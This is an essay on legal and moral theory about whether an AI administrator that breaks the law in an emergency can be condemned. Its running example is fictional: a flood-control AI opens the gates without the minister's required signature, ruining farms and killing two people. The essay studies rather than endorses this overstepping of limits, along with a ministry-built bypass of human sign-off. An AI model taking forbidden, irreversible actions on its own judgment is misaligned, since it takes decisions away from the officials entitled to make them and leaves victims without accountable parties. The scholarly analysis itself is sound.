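# Whether an AI administrator can itself be condemned for unlawful emergency action

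## An AI administrator that breaks the law in an emergency

An AI administrator is an AI system that makes and carries out decisions for a public authority without a human approving each one. It might run benefit payments, traffic or flood defences, and like a human official it can break the law. When human officials break the law because an emergency seems to leave no alternative, one school of constitutional theory would have the public judge them afterwards, and either approve what they did or condemn them for it. It is unclear whether anyone can condemn an AI administrator, or whether doing so would hold anybody to account or merely distract attention from the people who built, installed and supervised it.

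Automatic systems already hold narrow authority of this sort. The Maeslant Barrier protects the Dutch province of Zuid-Holland from storm surges. Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch water agency that manages it, states in *Maeslant Barrier* that the barrier closes fully automatically when the predicted water level near Rotterdam passes three metres above the national reference level. A team monitors the barrier whenever the agency expects flooding, and can intervene by hand. CGI, which built the decision system, reports that the responsible ministry thought it safer to let a computer decide. CGI also reports that humans fail in one decision in every thousand, though this is a supplier's figure from a page about its own product.

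The barrier follows fixed thresholds, and closing it breaks no law. A system with wider powers could face choices that its designers never settled. There is some precedent for machines holding public office and for machines acting unlawfully. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister, and in 2026 AI agents entered computer systems without authorisation.

### The flood case

The following case is fictional, and serves as the running example.

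An AI administrator runs a country's flood agency, reading the river gauges and opening and shutting the gates. A statute forbids anyone to flood land deliberately without the minister's signed order. One night the system forecasts that the river will overwhelm a town of 30,000 people. It tries to reach the minister and fails. With the water still rising, it opens the gates and lets the river out over farmland. The town stays dry, but the flood ruins 200 farms and kills two people.

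What the public ought to think of this depends on facts that the story so far leaves open. Three variants fill them in differently:

- Accurate forecast: the system was right about the river, and the town would have flooded if the gates had stayed shut.
- Faulty sensor: a broken gauge had misled the system. The town was never at risk, and the flooding achieved nothing.
- Built-in bypass: the ministry had set the system up beforehand to act unsigned, so that the minister would never have to sign. The forecast was accurate that night too, but the system would have opened the gates without an order whether or not anyone picked up the telephone.

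Four parties are involved besides the machine. The developer is the company that trained it. The deploying authority is the ministry that put it in charge of the gates. The minister heads the ministry and is the only person whose signature would have made the flooding lawful. The operator is the official on the night shift, who supervises the running system and can shut the gates by hand, though on this night he had only minutes to decide whether the system was mistaken. At the Maeslant Barrier, CGI corresponds to the developer, the ministry that chose the computer to the deploying authority, and Rijkswaterstaat's team to the operator.

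The minister and the ministry should be listed separately, following the distinction that *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) draws between AI systems, individual humans and institutions as actors in an AI accident. On the paper's account, an AI system can have tasks but no duties. An institution can have legal duties and owe money in its own name. A ministry also outlasts its ministers, so the officials who configured the gates in the built-in-bypass variant may have served under a different minister.

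The list also includes whoever made the broken gauge and whoever failed to replace it. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems*, a paper on how courts can oversee automated public decisions, reports a common worry in its field that accountability can be lost when agencies depend on vendors' tools and complicated chains of data, because these spread responsibility over many actors.

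### Why the flooding was extra-legal

Many governments have emergency powers, and officials who use them do not break the law, even when the results are drastic. Dutch water law has several such powers. A water-board rule in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen (2024), lets the board declare special circumstances and then forbid people to discharge water, even if they have a permit to do so. Another notice, in Officiële Bekendmakingen (2023), lists statutory powers that apply when dykes and other waterworks are in danger, including the power to take emergency measures.

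The invented statute contains a power of the same kind, since it lets the minister order a flood by signing. If the minister had signed, flooding the same two hundred farms would have been a lawful use of an emergency power. Without the signature, it was extra-legal action, meaning official action that breaks the law in force because an emergency seems to require it.

In *Chaos and Rules*, written after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal scholar Gross (2003) set out the best-known theory of how a democracy should treat unlawful emergency action. He began with the two usual views. On the "business as usual" view, the ordinary law applies in a crisis exactly as in peacetime. On "accommodation" views, new interpretations or special emergency legislation extend the law to cover what the government needs to do. Both assume that every response to an emergency must stay within the constitution,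 and Gross rejects that assumption. In his Extra-Legal Measures model, officials may act outside the law when they believe protecting the public requires it, provided they openly admit what they have done. The people then decide, directly or through their representatives, how to respond.

One possible response to an official's unlawful emergency action is to ratify it, or approve it afterward, for instance through an indemnity act, a statute that relieves officials of the legal consequences of what they did. The other is to hold the official responsible for the wrong and demand legal and political reparation. The official cannot know which response it will be until the verdict comes.

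In the Extra-Legal Measures model, the law still applies in a crisis and the official has broken it, which is why there is something to ratify. Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, distinguish this model from political realism, which holds that law and ethics have little bearing on the survival of states. They quote the American statesman Dean Acheson, who held that the 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba was not a legal issue.

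Gross's model fits the flood case imperfectly. One minor difficulty is that he wrote mainly about war, rebellion and terrorism, although he allows that parts of his argument extend to natural disasters. A larger difficulty is that his model requires somebody who believes the act is necessary, owns up to it and then faces the public, and it is not obvious that an AI administrator can do any of those things. The built-in-bypass variant makes this worse, because the ministry arranged to keep the official who ought to own up out of the decision.

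### Causing, answering, deserving blame and paying

The question "Who is responsible for the flood?" has several correct answers because "responsible" has several senses. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 handbook chapter, distinguishes three; Porter and colleagues use four, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart; and Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, has six. Writers on AI also tend to blur related terms. *Ethical issues raised by artificial intelligence and big data in population health*, a review of that literature, notes that authors can use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. Four distinctions are enough for the flood case.

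Causing harm is the widest of them. Porter and colleagues adopt a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. It need not be the only cause, the main cause or a person. In the faulty-sensor variant, both the AI administrator and the gauge caused the two deaths. Causing a death does not by itself imply fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a careful laboratory scientist who gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and drops a tube of poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she is not to blame for them as she would be if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

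People are answerable for something when others may rightly ask them to explain and justify it. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), gives the example of a driver who has run into a parked car. The owner may expect an explanation but should not blame him straight away, since he may have swerved to avoid a child. Similarly, the minister must explain to parliament why nobody could reach her that night, even if she was under anaesthetic. Duff points out that some offences in English law work this way. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food has to answer in court once the prosecution proves the sale, but escapes conviction by proving that she took all reasonable precautions. A legislature could treat unsigned flooding the same way and require the ministry to account for every instance.

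It is harder to say whether the AI administrator itself could answer for the flood. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* holds that a system cannot answer for its own output, so the obligation must attach to institutional roles, such as manufacturer and regulator. In *Does Accountability Require Agency?*, the philosopher Vierkant (2026) finds the idea of holding an algorithmic agent to account ambiguous. Holding it to account could be purely a means to good consequences, or it could necessarily include some help for the agent towards becoming one that can answer. On the first reading, a machine's inner capacities might not matter much.

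People are blameworthy if they deserve blame, which takes more than having something to explain. Duff reports that the usual conditions are control and knowledge, meaning that the agent could have done otherwise and knew or should have known what would follow. What people should have known depends partly on their job, because a job's duties include finding certain things out. In the built-in-bypass variant, the officials who configured the system chose what happened and knew it was unlawful, so they are blameworthy unless they have a good defence. An operator who relied on a gauge he had no reason to doubt is probably not blameworthy.

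Liability here means a legal duty to pay or repair, and it may fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Even if the forecast was accurate and everyone behaved well, the state may owe the two hundred farmers compensation. Duff uses "liability" differently, for being open to blame or conviction, and Porter and colleagues use it for being open to legal sanction. Duff's objection to convicting people without fault shows why these senses should be kept separate. Under English law, a person who causes polluting matter to enter certain waters commits an offence even if they could not have known it was happening. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust because a conviction censures the person as a wrongdoer. A duty to compensate need not carry any censure, so a government could pay the farmers in full without settling whether anyone should be condemned.

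### Condemning an act and condemning an agent

Condemnation here means publicly judging that an act was wrong and deciding to hold it against a particular agent. An act can be judged wrong without being held against the agent, as Duff's distinction between justification and excuse shows. A justification defends the act, while an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but defends the agent. A driver who hits a parked car to avoid a child has a justification, because he did the right thing in the circumstances. A driver who hits one because his well-maintained steering suddenly fails has an excuse. He had no good reason to damage the car, but he was not at fault.

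In the accurate-forecast variant, the natural defence is that the act was justified because thirty thousand people were in danger and flooding farmland was the lesser harm. The public might accept it and ratify the act. It might also reject this defence because the statute reserved the choice for an elected minister, and a good outcome does not entitle a machine to make it. In the faulty-sensor variant, the act cannot be justified because the flood saved nobody. The public can condemn the act by declaring that the gates should have stayed shut, but it still has to ask whether any agent deserves condemnation for it.

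Duff describes another way to avoid condemnation, which matters more for machines than for ministers. A driver who was unconscious at the wheel after a fit that nobody could have foreseen denies that he acted at all, rather than offering a justification or an excuse. Anyone who thinks that an AI administrator is not an agent is making a similar denial on its behalf. The opening of the gates would then be an event, like a tree falling on the lock, and only human acts before or after it could be condemned.

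Those earlier acts can need a separate verdict in any case. In the case of the built-in bypass, the public could reasonably approve the opening of the gates, which saved the town, and still condemn the ministry for an arrangement that took the decision away from the minister in advance. A single vote on "what happened that night" would not cover that arrangement.

A sanction is a burden such as dismissal, a fine or imprisonment, and is distinct from condemnation. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* stresses that a responsible person is a rightful candidate for punishment but need not be punished. Parliament could condemn the minister but leave her in office. The ministry could also switch off the AI administrator without condemning it, much as it would replace the gauge.

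The flood first raises the question of whether the public can condemn the machine at all. Porter and colleagues report a consensus that present AI systems lack the kind of agency that moral or legal responsibility requires, but the grounds for that view differ, and some of them might not hold for every future system. If they fail, it would still be unclear what condemning a machine would consist of, since it has no career to lose and no money of its own. If they hold, the question becomes whether the developer, the ministry, the minister or the operator did enough, and knew enough, to deserve condemnation for a decision that none of them took that night. Whatever the machine deserves, condemning it for opening the gates may also lead the public to lose interest in the people who gave it the power to do so.

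## What condemning a lawbreaking official is meant to achieve

In Gross's model, an official who breaks the law in an emergency does not know whether the public will thank him or ruin him, and Gross expects that doubt to stop him from breaking it lightly. Condemnation also serves other purposes, both in this model and in the older theories behind it. Replacing the official with a machine would undermine some of these purposes more than others.

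### How the extra-legal measures model works

Suppose for now that a human director runs the flood agency and cannot reach the minister. Under Gross's model, he has no permission to open the gates. If he opens them anyway, he must admit that he broke the law, give his reasons and accept whatever the public decides.

In Gross's own, harsher example, the police hold a woman who they are certain has planted a bomb in a shopping mall. Thousands of people may die, and only torture will make her say where it is. Gross assumes all of this for the sake of argument and admits that critics could contest every element. He predicts that the police will torture her whether or not the law allows it, and will afterwards either deny it or argue that it was legal. He would rather keep an absolute ban on torture that officials may break and then admit to breaking. He thinks an exception written into the law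 would invite manipulation and spread to other cases.

If the public rejects what the official did, he may have to resign or face impeachment, criminal charges, or civil suits. He may also lose the next election, and people may come to see him as willing to act illegally. The model does not specify which of these will follow.

Approval also takes several forms. A legislature can pass an indemnity act, or voters can re-elect a president who was open about what he had authorised. Prosecutors can decline to bring charges, a jury can refuse to convict, and the authorities can pardon a convicted official. For Gross, whether any of this makes the act lawful depends on the terms of the particular ratification, and victims may be able to claim compensation even after it. If the public does nothing, the official can still be taken to court.

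### A right choice that still wrongs somebody

A distinction that Gross takes from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum explains how people could condemn a director who had saved a town of 30,000. The "obvious question" is what to do, which in an emergency usually means asking which option does the most good for the most people. The "tragic question" is whether any of the options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. If the forecast is right, the obvious question has a fairly easy answer, which is to open the gates. The tragic question is harder because leaving the gates shut abandons the town, while opening them kills two people and takes a decision away from the elected minister to whom the statute gave it.

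People who agree that the director did the sensible thing can therefore still refuse to approve it. Gross also separates the two decisions in time. The director has to act that night. He should think about the tragic question himself, but the public makes the final decision on it after the water has gone down.

Gross finds this separation lacking in John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher whose theory of "prerogative" is the ancestor of his own. Locke thought that legislators could not foresee everything, so a ruler may act without the law, and sometimes against it, for the public good. If the act does serve the public good, Locke counts it as legitimate and requires nothing more, because the people have already given general, unspoken consent to such acts. If they think the ruler has abused the power, they can only revolt. Gross objects that Locke demands too little of officials,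 who need only aim at the public good, and of citizens, who need not do anything. Gross wants citizens' approval to be explicit, specific to one act, and given afterwards.

McCardle (2022) argues in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures* that Gross misreads Locke. In McCardle's view, Locke treats the public good as itself a legal standard, so a ruler who breaks the letter of the law to serve it is not acting entirely outside the law. Gross's objection to consent given in advance does not depend on who is right, and it matters a good deal for machines.

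The idea that an official can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong in doing it comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who called it the problem of "dirty hands" in a 1973 essay. As Gross summarises him, a moral person who is not a politician would refuse to do the terrible thing, an immoral politician would do it and pretend that his hands were clean, and a moral politician would do it and admit that it was wrong. Walzer thought that if anyone enforced moral rules as courts enforce legal ones, we would honour the moral politician for the good he had done and also punish him for the bad, and the same would apply to the flood director.

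Gross is less sure about punishment. Officials who are certain they will be punished may keep the gates shut when they ought to open them, so it may be better to punish some and let others off. Much of his model is an attempt to work out who decides which officials to punish.

### Captain Little and the *Flying Fish*

In an American case, a court and a legislature shared that decision. In 1799 the United States and France were fighting at sea, and Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's instructions to the navy also covered ships coming from French ports. On 2 December Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish ship sailing from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to St. Thomas. (Gross says the ship was sailing from France to Denmark, but the court's opinion names the two Caribbean ports.) Little had followed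 the president's order, but the statute did not authorise the capture because the ship was coming from a French port.

The trial judge returned the ship and cargo but refused damages because, according to Chief Justice Marshall's opinion in *Little v. Barreme*, he thought there was probable cause to suspect the ship was American. The circuit court reversed the refusal and awarded $8,504 in damages, according to the published report of the case. The Supreme Court upheld the award on 27 February 1804. Marshall held that the president's instructions could not legalise what would have been a plain trespass without them. He admitted that he had at first been inclined to let the orders excuse Little from paying.

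Little then asked Congress for relief. The Committee of Claims reported on his petition in 1806, and on 17 January 1807 Congress passed an act for his benefit, which appears among the *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*. The act required the government's accounting officers to settle his damages, interest and charges, so the Treasury paid. Congress had decided that Little should not bear the cost, but the ruling that the seizure was illegal still stood, and Gross sees no sign that Congress meant to make the seizure lawful.

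The case only partly fits Gross's model. Little was obeying orders, so he had not knowingly broken the law and then admitted it, as the model requires. Adams had gone beyond the statute, yet the court held Little liable for the damages. Gross also stresses that Little could not count on Congress to rescue him, but Pfander and Hunt (2010) later found, in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, that Congress indemnified officers fairly routinely in this period. In the same session, for instance, Congress repaid the collector of New York for damages he had paid over the seizure of two ships. An officer who knew of this practice had less to fear than Gross suggests.

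The relief could be slow, however. In early 1815 General Andrew Jackson ignored a court's order in New Orleans and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. The judge fined him $1,000 for contempt, and Jackson waited twenty-nine years for Congress to repay him. Today, as Gross concedes, the American government practically always pays when someone sues a federal official for violating the constitution. If that is so, damages alone will not deter many officials, and Gross's model must depend on losses the government cannot reimburse, such as a career, a reputation or time in prison.

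### The charge of lawlessness

The main objection to Gross's model, pressed hardest by the legal theorist David Dyzenhaus, is that it licenses officials to break the law. As McCardle reports the argument, a state consists of its laws, so nothing its officials do outside the law carries any authority. On this view, Gross creates a legal "black hole" by letting officials act outside the law.

Gross himself raises a more practical version of the objection. Officials who get away with breaking the law once may do it again, and citizens may copy them. An official who will break one rule may also break the rule that he must admit it. Thomas Jefferson, one of Gross's main historical examples, believed that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 went beyond the constitution, but he admitted this in a private letter rather than publicly. Gross also accepts that his model puts no limit on what a public may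 ratify. He answers that no constitution will save people who have stopped caring about liberty. That may be true, but it leaves anyone the majority decides to sacrifice without protection.

His stronger reply is that the usual alternative, in which judges stretch the law to cover an emergency measure, does more damage because the stretched law outlives the emergency. Justice Robert Jackson made this point in 1944, when the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes. A military order would lapse, he wrote, but a ruling that approved it would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to pick up. An openly illegal act sets no such precedent, and the official who admits to it concedes that the rule still binds him.

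Gross adds that illegality is itself a deterrent, because an official who knows that he is about to commit an offence, and will have to defend it in public, has good reason to look for another way. Gross takes up the point again in *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility* (2008), which asks whether the burden on such an official would be so heavy that only extraordinary circumstances could induce anyone to act, and answers that this is the intended effect.

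There is little evidence on how far the prospect of condemnation deters officials. Westbrook (2019), in *Legality and Morality in International Law*, applies the model to the missile strikes on Syria that followed chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018, treating other governments as the public. Most international lawyers thought the strikes unlawful. Westbrook argues that the attacking states could expect to have to defend themselves before the UN Security Council, and that this gave them a reason not to act.

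The order of events suggests that condemnation did little to deter a second strike. The United States struck Syria alone in 2017. Ten states endorsed the strike in the Security Council the next day, and only Iran, Syria and Russia condemned it as unlawful. A year later the United States struck again with Britain and France, and many governments again expressed support. All three countries may have inferred from the lenient verdict in 2017 roughly how the next strike would be judged. Westbrook concedes that there is a danger of a slippery slope.

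McCardle raises a different objection on behalf of the victims. Someone the state has wronged needs a court to rule so definitively, and that public recognition loses its worth if everyone knows that politicians may in effect reverse it. In the case of the *Flying Fish*, the ship's owners kept their judgment and Congress changed only who paid, which suggests that the force of the objection depends on the kind of ratification. The objection is much stronger against an indemnity act that stops victims from suing. Under such an act, the families of the two people who died in the flood might never hear a judge say that the gates should have stayed shut.

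### Four jobs for condemnation

Together, Gross and Walzer give condemnation four purposes in an emergency. It deters officials from breaking the law casually. It upholds the broken rule by treating the act as a breach even when it did some good. It imposes a penalty on the person who acted, as Walzer thought should happen to a politician with dirty hands. It is also part of a process that makes the public take a stand. Gross wants citizens to be unable to claim that nobody told them, and he counts even their silence as a choice for which they are responsible.

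Some of these purposes can be achieved without the others. The Supreme Court upheld the rule against Little, but Congress relieved him of paying. A minister who resigns quietly before any parliamentary debate loses office, but the public is spared from taking a stand. A machine might therefore be a suitable target for some of these purposes and useless for others.

### Putting the AI administrator in the director's place

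In the accurate-forecast variant, upholding the rule seems to be the purpose of condemnation that carries over most easily from the director to the AI administrator. A court can declare the flooding unlawful, and parliament can resolve that nobody may flood land without a signed order, however good the forecast. Neither needs a theory of what goes on inside the AI, because they are judging the act.

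If parliament approves of the flooding instead, then on Gross's view the ratification covers that occasion only. A human director whom parliament has forgiven once will probably still hesitate the next time, since parliament may be less generous. But the AI administrator, unless somebody alters it, will open the gates again whenever the readings look the same, and so will every copy of it that runs on another river. If parliament approves of one opening and leaves the system unchanged, it very nearly approves of the next one in advance. That comes close to Locke's prerogative, with the public consenting to a general power that it never has to review again. Parliament could avoid this by having the ministry change the system even after a favourable verdict, though that would seem a strange way to treat a vindicated official. In the built-in-bypass variant, the ministry had already set up such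 a standing power before the river rose.

Making the public take a stand is harder, because it depends on an honest account of what happened. The machine may have an advantage here, since it could keep a complete log of the gauge readings, the forecast and the failed calls to the minister, whereas a frightened official might remember the night in whatever way suited him. But the log would not achieve everything Gross wants from an admission. People take the director seriously partly because he exposes himself by owning up. A log exposes nobody unless someone publishes it, and the ministry that holds it may have its own reasons to present the night favourably.

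Gross also wants reasons that go beyond the practical. The log would show the practical reason for the choice, with 30,000 people on one side and 200 farms on the other, but not why a machine was entitled to make that choice for the farmers. An AI system could write them a moving explanation. Whether that explanation would give the system's own reasons or just be a well-written text depends on what sort of thing the system is.

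Replacing a human official with an AI administrator fails most plainly when someone has to bear the penalty. The AI has no salary, pension or seat to lose. The state can compensate the farmers, and public money eventually covered the damages in the case of the *Flying Fish* too. But Little remained personally liable for nearly three years after the Supreme Court ruled, and he had to petition for relief. With an AI administrator, taxpayers are liable from the start. Nor does anyone carry the knowledge of having done wrong, as Walzer's politician does. People might still switch the system off or retrain it, but whether either would count as penalizing it is a separate question.

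Deterrence is weaker for the same reason. If parliament threatened to condemn the next AI administrator that opened the gates without the required signature, the threat would not change the AI's behavior unless somebody had built it to respond to such threats. The threat might well deter the ministry's officials from installing such a system, because they have careers to lose.

### Training a system to expect rejection

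A defender of AI administrators could reply that the developer should build the system to respond to the prospect of condemnation. The developer could train it to estimate how likely the public is to reject an unsigned flooding, and to hold back when rejection is likely.

As an invented example, suppose the system assigns 100 points to saving the town and minus 30 to the harm to the farmland. It then subtracts a penalty of 200 points multiplied by the chance that the public will reject what it did. If that chance is 20 per cent, the penalty is 40 and the total is plus 30, so the system opens the gates. If the chance is 50 per cent, the penalty is 100 and the total is minus 30, so the gates stay shut.

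From the outside, this looks much like a cautious director who worries about his job. It may be good enough if we only want deterrence to prevent floods caused by carelessness. It could even work better than it does with human directors, who can panic and who have little reason to worry about their jobs if they retire next month.

The 200-point penalty is not the same as having something to lose, however, because it is only a setting that the developer or the ministry chose. If the system opens the gates and parliament then condemns the flood, the system loses neither the 200 points nor anything else, and it will behave the same way next time unless somebody retrains it. If the ministry found the system too cautious, it could lower the penalty to 50, and the system would then open the gates even at a 50 per cent chance of rejection. Governments can also reduce a human official's fear by promising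 to cover his costs, but Congress covered Little's costs in public, for him alone, and after the event.

The chance that the public will reject an act also depends on how unpopular the act is, which may have little to do with how wrong it is. A town of 30,000 has far more votes than the owners of 200 farms. A system that predicted opinion well would learn that it can break the law safely as long as the victims are few. Gross notes a similar worry about presidents, because the political process tends to sustain their popular measures even when those measures sacrifice a small group. But he expects a human official to feel uneasy about breaking the law at all, and to remember that the public may judge the act wrongly. The more accurately a system predicts the public's verdict, the less that uncertainty restrains it.

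Parliament, rather than the ministry, could set the penalty by statute. The system would then be exactly as cautious as parliament wanted. But parliament would also have written an exception into the flood law, allowing a machine to flood land without a signature whenever the total is above zero. Gross devised his model to keep such exceptions out of the law.

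## Whether an AI system can deserve condemnation

Parliament can declare the flooding unlawful without deciding what sort of thing opened the gates. If it also condemns the AI administrator, it makes a further claim, that the system deserves to have the wrong held against it. The usual argument against that claim is short:

1. An agent deserves condemnation only if it broke a duty that bound it and has the capacities that make blame appropriate.
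2. AI systems either have no such duties or lack those capacities.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot deserve condemnation.

To show that an AI system can deserve condemnation, one has to show both that some duty binds it and that it has the right capacities. An agent with those capacities is a fitting target, meaning that condemning it is deserved and not merely useful. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, compare blaming something that is not blameworthy to being amused by a joke that is not funny. An official may have good reason to laugh at a minister's unfunny joke, and there may likewise be good reason to condemn a machine that does not deserve it.

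### Whether a machine can break the law

The flood statute forbids anyone to flood land without a signed order, and a court would normally take "anyone" to mean any person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern law always directs its commands at human beings in the end. It governs companies through the people who act for them, and it does not treat animals as able to break it. In 2014 a New York court said that chimpanzees cannot bear any legal duties. AI systems are in much the same position. O'Keefe writes in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025) that telling AI systems to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows to follow it, because no law applies to them. Strictly speaking, then, the AI administrator did not break the flood statute, although the ministry may have.

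One remedy, which O'Keefe calls the Fictive Approach, leaves the law unchanged and treats an AI system as if it "breaks" a law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The approach suits the flood case, because a human director who opened the gates without the required signature would plainly have broken the statute. But it provides only a standard for judging the act. It gives the machine no duty of its own, so it cannot support the claim that the machine failed in a duty. O'Keefe also expects the analogy with humans to fail once AI systems routinely do things that no human can, such as copying themselves and handing tasks to the copies.

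He would rather give AI agents real duties. He and his co-authors define a "legal actor" as an entity that the law recognises as taking its own actions and that has legal duties. It need not have rights, so it need not be a legal person. They would impose a duty on an entity only if it can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour accordingly. They argue that if a knife could perceive that somebody was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They think existing AI systems reason about legal texts well enough to be candidates for legal duties.

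There are few precedents for duties without rights. Young children and people in comas have rights with few or no duties, but O'Keefe and colleagues record only one example of the reverse, enslaved people, whose treatment they reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a more acceptable precedent in Spain's entities without legal personality. Spanish tax law, for instance, can treat an undivided inheritance as a taxpayer. However, people still act for the inheritance, so the precedent does not fully cover a system that acts by itself.

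Another objection is that most serious offences require a mental state, such as intent or knowledge, and that machines have none. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer mental states from outward evidence and could do the same for machines. A court might hold, for example, that an AI system "knows" any information it received as input. If that fails, the legislature could write offences for AI agents that don't require a mental state. An AI agent would then commit "deceptive business practice*" (the asterisk marks the AI version of the offence) if it made a false statement to obtain property when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm.

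This may be a sensible way to regulate machines, but it gives up on the question of whether they deserve condemnation. O'Keefe and colleagues say that whether AI agents make harmful false statements should matter more to public policy than whether they are morally culpable. If a legislature adopted their proposal, the AI administrator would have broken the law, but that would not make it a wrongdoer.

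The legal scholar Waltermann takes the opposite view in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021), rejecting the assumption that the law can hold an entity responsible only if it has some special characteristic, such as consciousness or free will. She argues that law is a social construct, so lawmakers can attach responsibility to entities that lack any such characteristic. That seems right for liability, but condemnation censures its target as a wrongdoer, which is why Duff objected to convicting people without fault, and no statute can make that censure accurate. Waltermann also denies that there is any "real" agency for the law to match. If she is right, the machine is no worse a target than the minister, but only because her view also weakens the case for condemning the minister.

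The proposal aims to have AI agents in high-stakes government work refuse to break a core set of constitutional and criminal laws. Writing for Lawfare, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their superiors and willing to break the law for them. If the core set included the flood statute, a law-following system would have kept the gates shut and the town would have flooded. The system would have taken no extra-legal action, so the public would have had nothing to ratify or condemn. Parliament would have to decide whether to condemn such a system only if the design had failed or the statute lay outside the core set.

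### What theories of blame require of a target

Giving the machine a legal duty therefore answers only part of the argument. The rest depends on which capacities something needs in order to deserve blame, and the main theories disagree on this.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson described resentment, gratitude and indignation as "reactive attitudes", which people feel in response to the good or ill will that others show them. A man who treads on a woman's hand by accident may hurt her as much as one who does it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives her a reason for resentment. Strawson observed that people often suspend resentment towards young children or the severely mentally ill, and think instead about how to manage or treat them. Engineers take that attitude to a faulty flood system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)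 cites the ethicist Placani, who holds that neither trust nor goodwill can move an AI system. If so, the system has no will towards the farmers for them to resent.

People still blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants assigned fairly similar blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot. Such findings suggest that many people would naturally condemn the AI administrator, but natural reactions can be mistaken. *Who is responsible?* (2025) reports the philosopher Manne's criticism that reactive attitudes, such as blame, often follow differences in power and keep vulnerable groups in line. According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), AI agents can also disrupt how people normally regulate these attitudes, which can do victims a second, "hermeneutic" harm by damaging their ability to make sense of what happened.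 A farmer who is furious with the system and then learns that there is nobody to be furious with might suffer this harm.

Joel Feinberg, in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), held that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking fine, because a community uses it to express resentment and disapproval. A government can also use this expression to disavow an act. If a pilot from one country fires on another country's aircraft, his government can punish him to show that he did not act in its name. A government might try to disavow the flood in the same way, by punishing the flood system. But punishing the pilot works as a disavowal only because people believe that he could have chosen otherwise, even though Feinberg's theory seems to demand little of the target, since much of the message is meant for others. A ministry that picked the flood system's settings and then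 denounced the system would be disavowing its own decision.

Duff demands much more in *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001). He distinguishes expressing censure, which needs no listener, from communicating it, which needs someone who can understand and respond. He thinks punishment should try to persuade offenders to recognise the wrong, repent and make amends. Duff's offender has to understand why the deed was wrong and be sorry for it. An AI administrator built on a language model could fluently accept censure and write a touching apology, but the apology alone would not prove that it understood the wrong and was sorry.

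T. M. Scanlon's account seems easier to apply to machines. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he treats blame as a change in a relationship. A person who stops confiding in a friend who betrayed her is blaming the friend, even if she never gets angry. Altehenger and Menges note in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024) that Scanlon extends the idea to colleagues, companies and countries. Farmers who once trusted the flood system, and who now keep their cattle on high ground whatever it forecasts, have changed how they deal with it, as they would with an unreliable gauge that nobody blames. The change counts as blame in Scanlon's sense only if the system had attitudes towards the farmers that damaged the relationship.

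Altehenger and Menges argue that blaming an AI system can make sense whether or not it deserves blame. Blame lets people protest, and it shows victims and bystanders which norms the blamer stands by. Neither use requires the target to understand the blame. Their example is people today who protest against what American slaveholders did, though the slaveholders are long dead. Altehenger and Menges do not defend blame as retribution, because they reject retribution in general and because blame probably cannot harm present systems.

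The example of the slaveholders shows that a target of blame need not be able to hear it. But the slaveholders had been capable of wrongdoing, so the example leaves open whether a target must have had that capacity at some point. The farmers could also protest just as well by blaming the ministry. Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is some reason to blame machines, which other reasons may outweigh. The existence of another target that deserves the blame would be a strong reason against blaming the machine.

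### Control, reasons and knowledge

Nearly every theory of blame requires some control over the act. The AI administrator had control in an ordinary sense, since it could open the gates or leave them shut. Philosophers such as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza also ask whether the process behind a decision responds to reasons, so that a good enough reason to act differently would have changed the outcome. This is easier to test in a machine than in a minister, because engineers could restore the system to its state before the decision and rerun the night with a lower river, or with the minister answering the telephone and refusing to sign. If the gates stayed shut in those runs, the decision to open them depended on facts that count as reasons.

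In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, the engineer Joseph Keshet (2026) argues that no such test could be enough, because responsibility requires an agent whose actions express its own commitments. Such an agent needs states that are about something for the agent itself. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is none. A thermometer that displays the wrong temperature is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its display is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect. He adds that a responsible agent must be able to recognise its acts as its own, and he finds no sign that language models do.

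Keshet supports this by describing how language models work. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. The same prompt can therefore produce different outputs, but Keshet points out that this randomness is not choice. He does not think longer written reasoning changes this. A reasoning model may generate several candidate answers and select the most consistent one, but in his view it never weighs them as reasons or endorses the one it selects.

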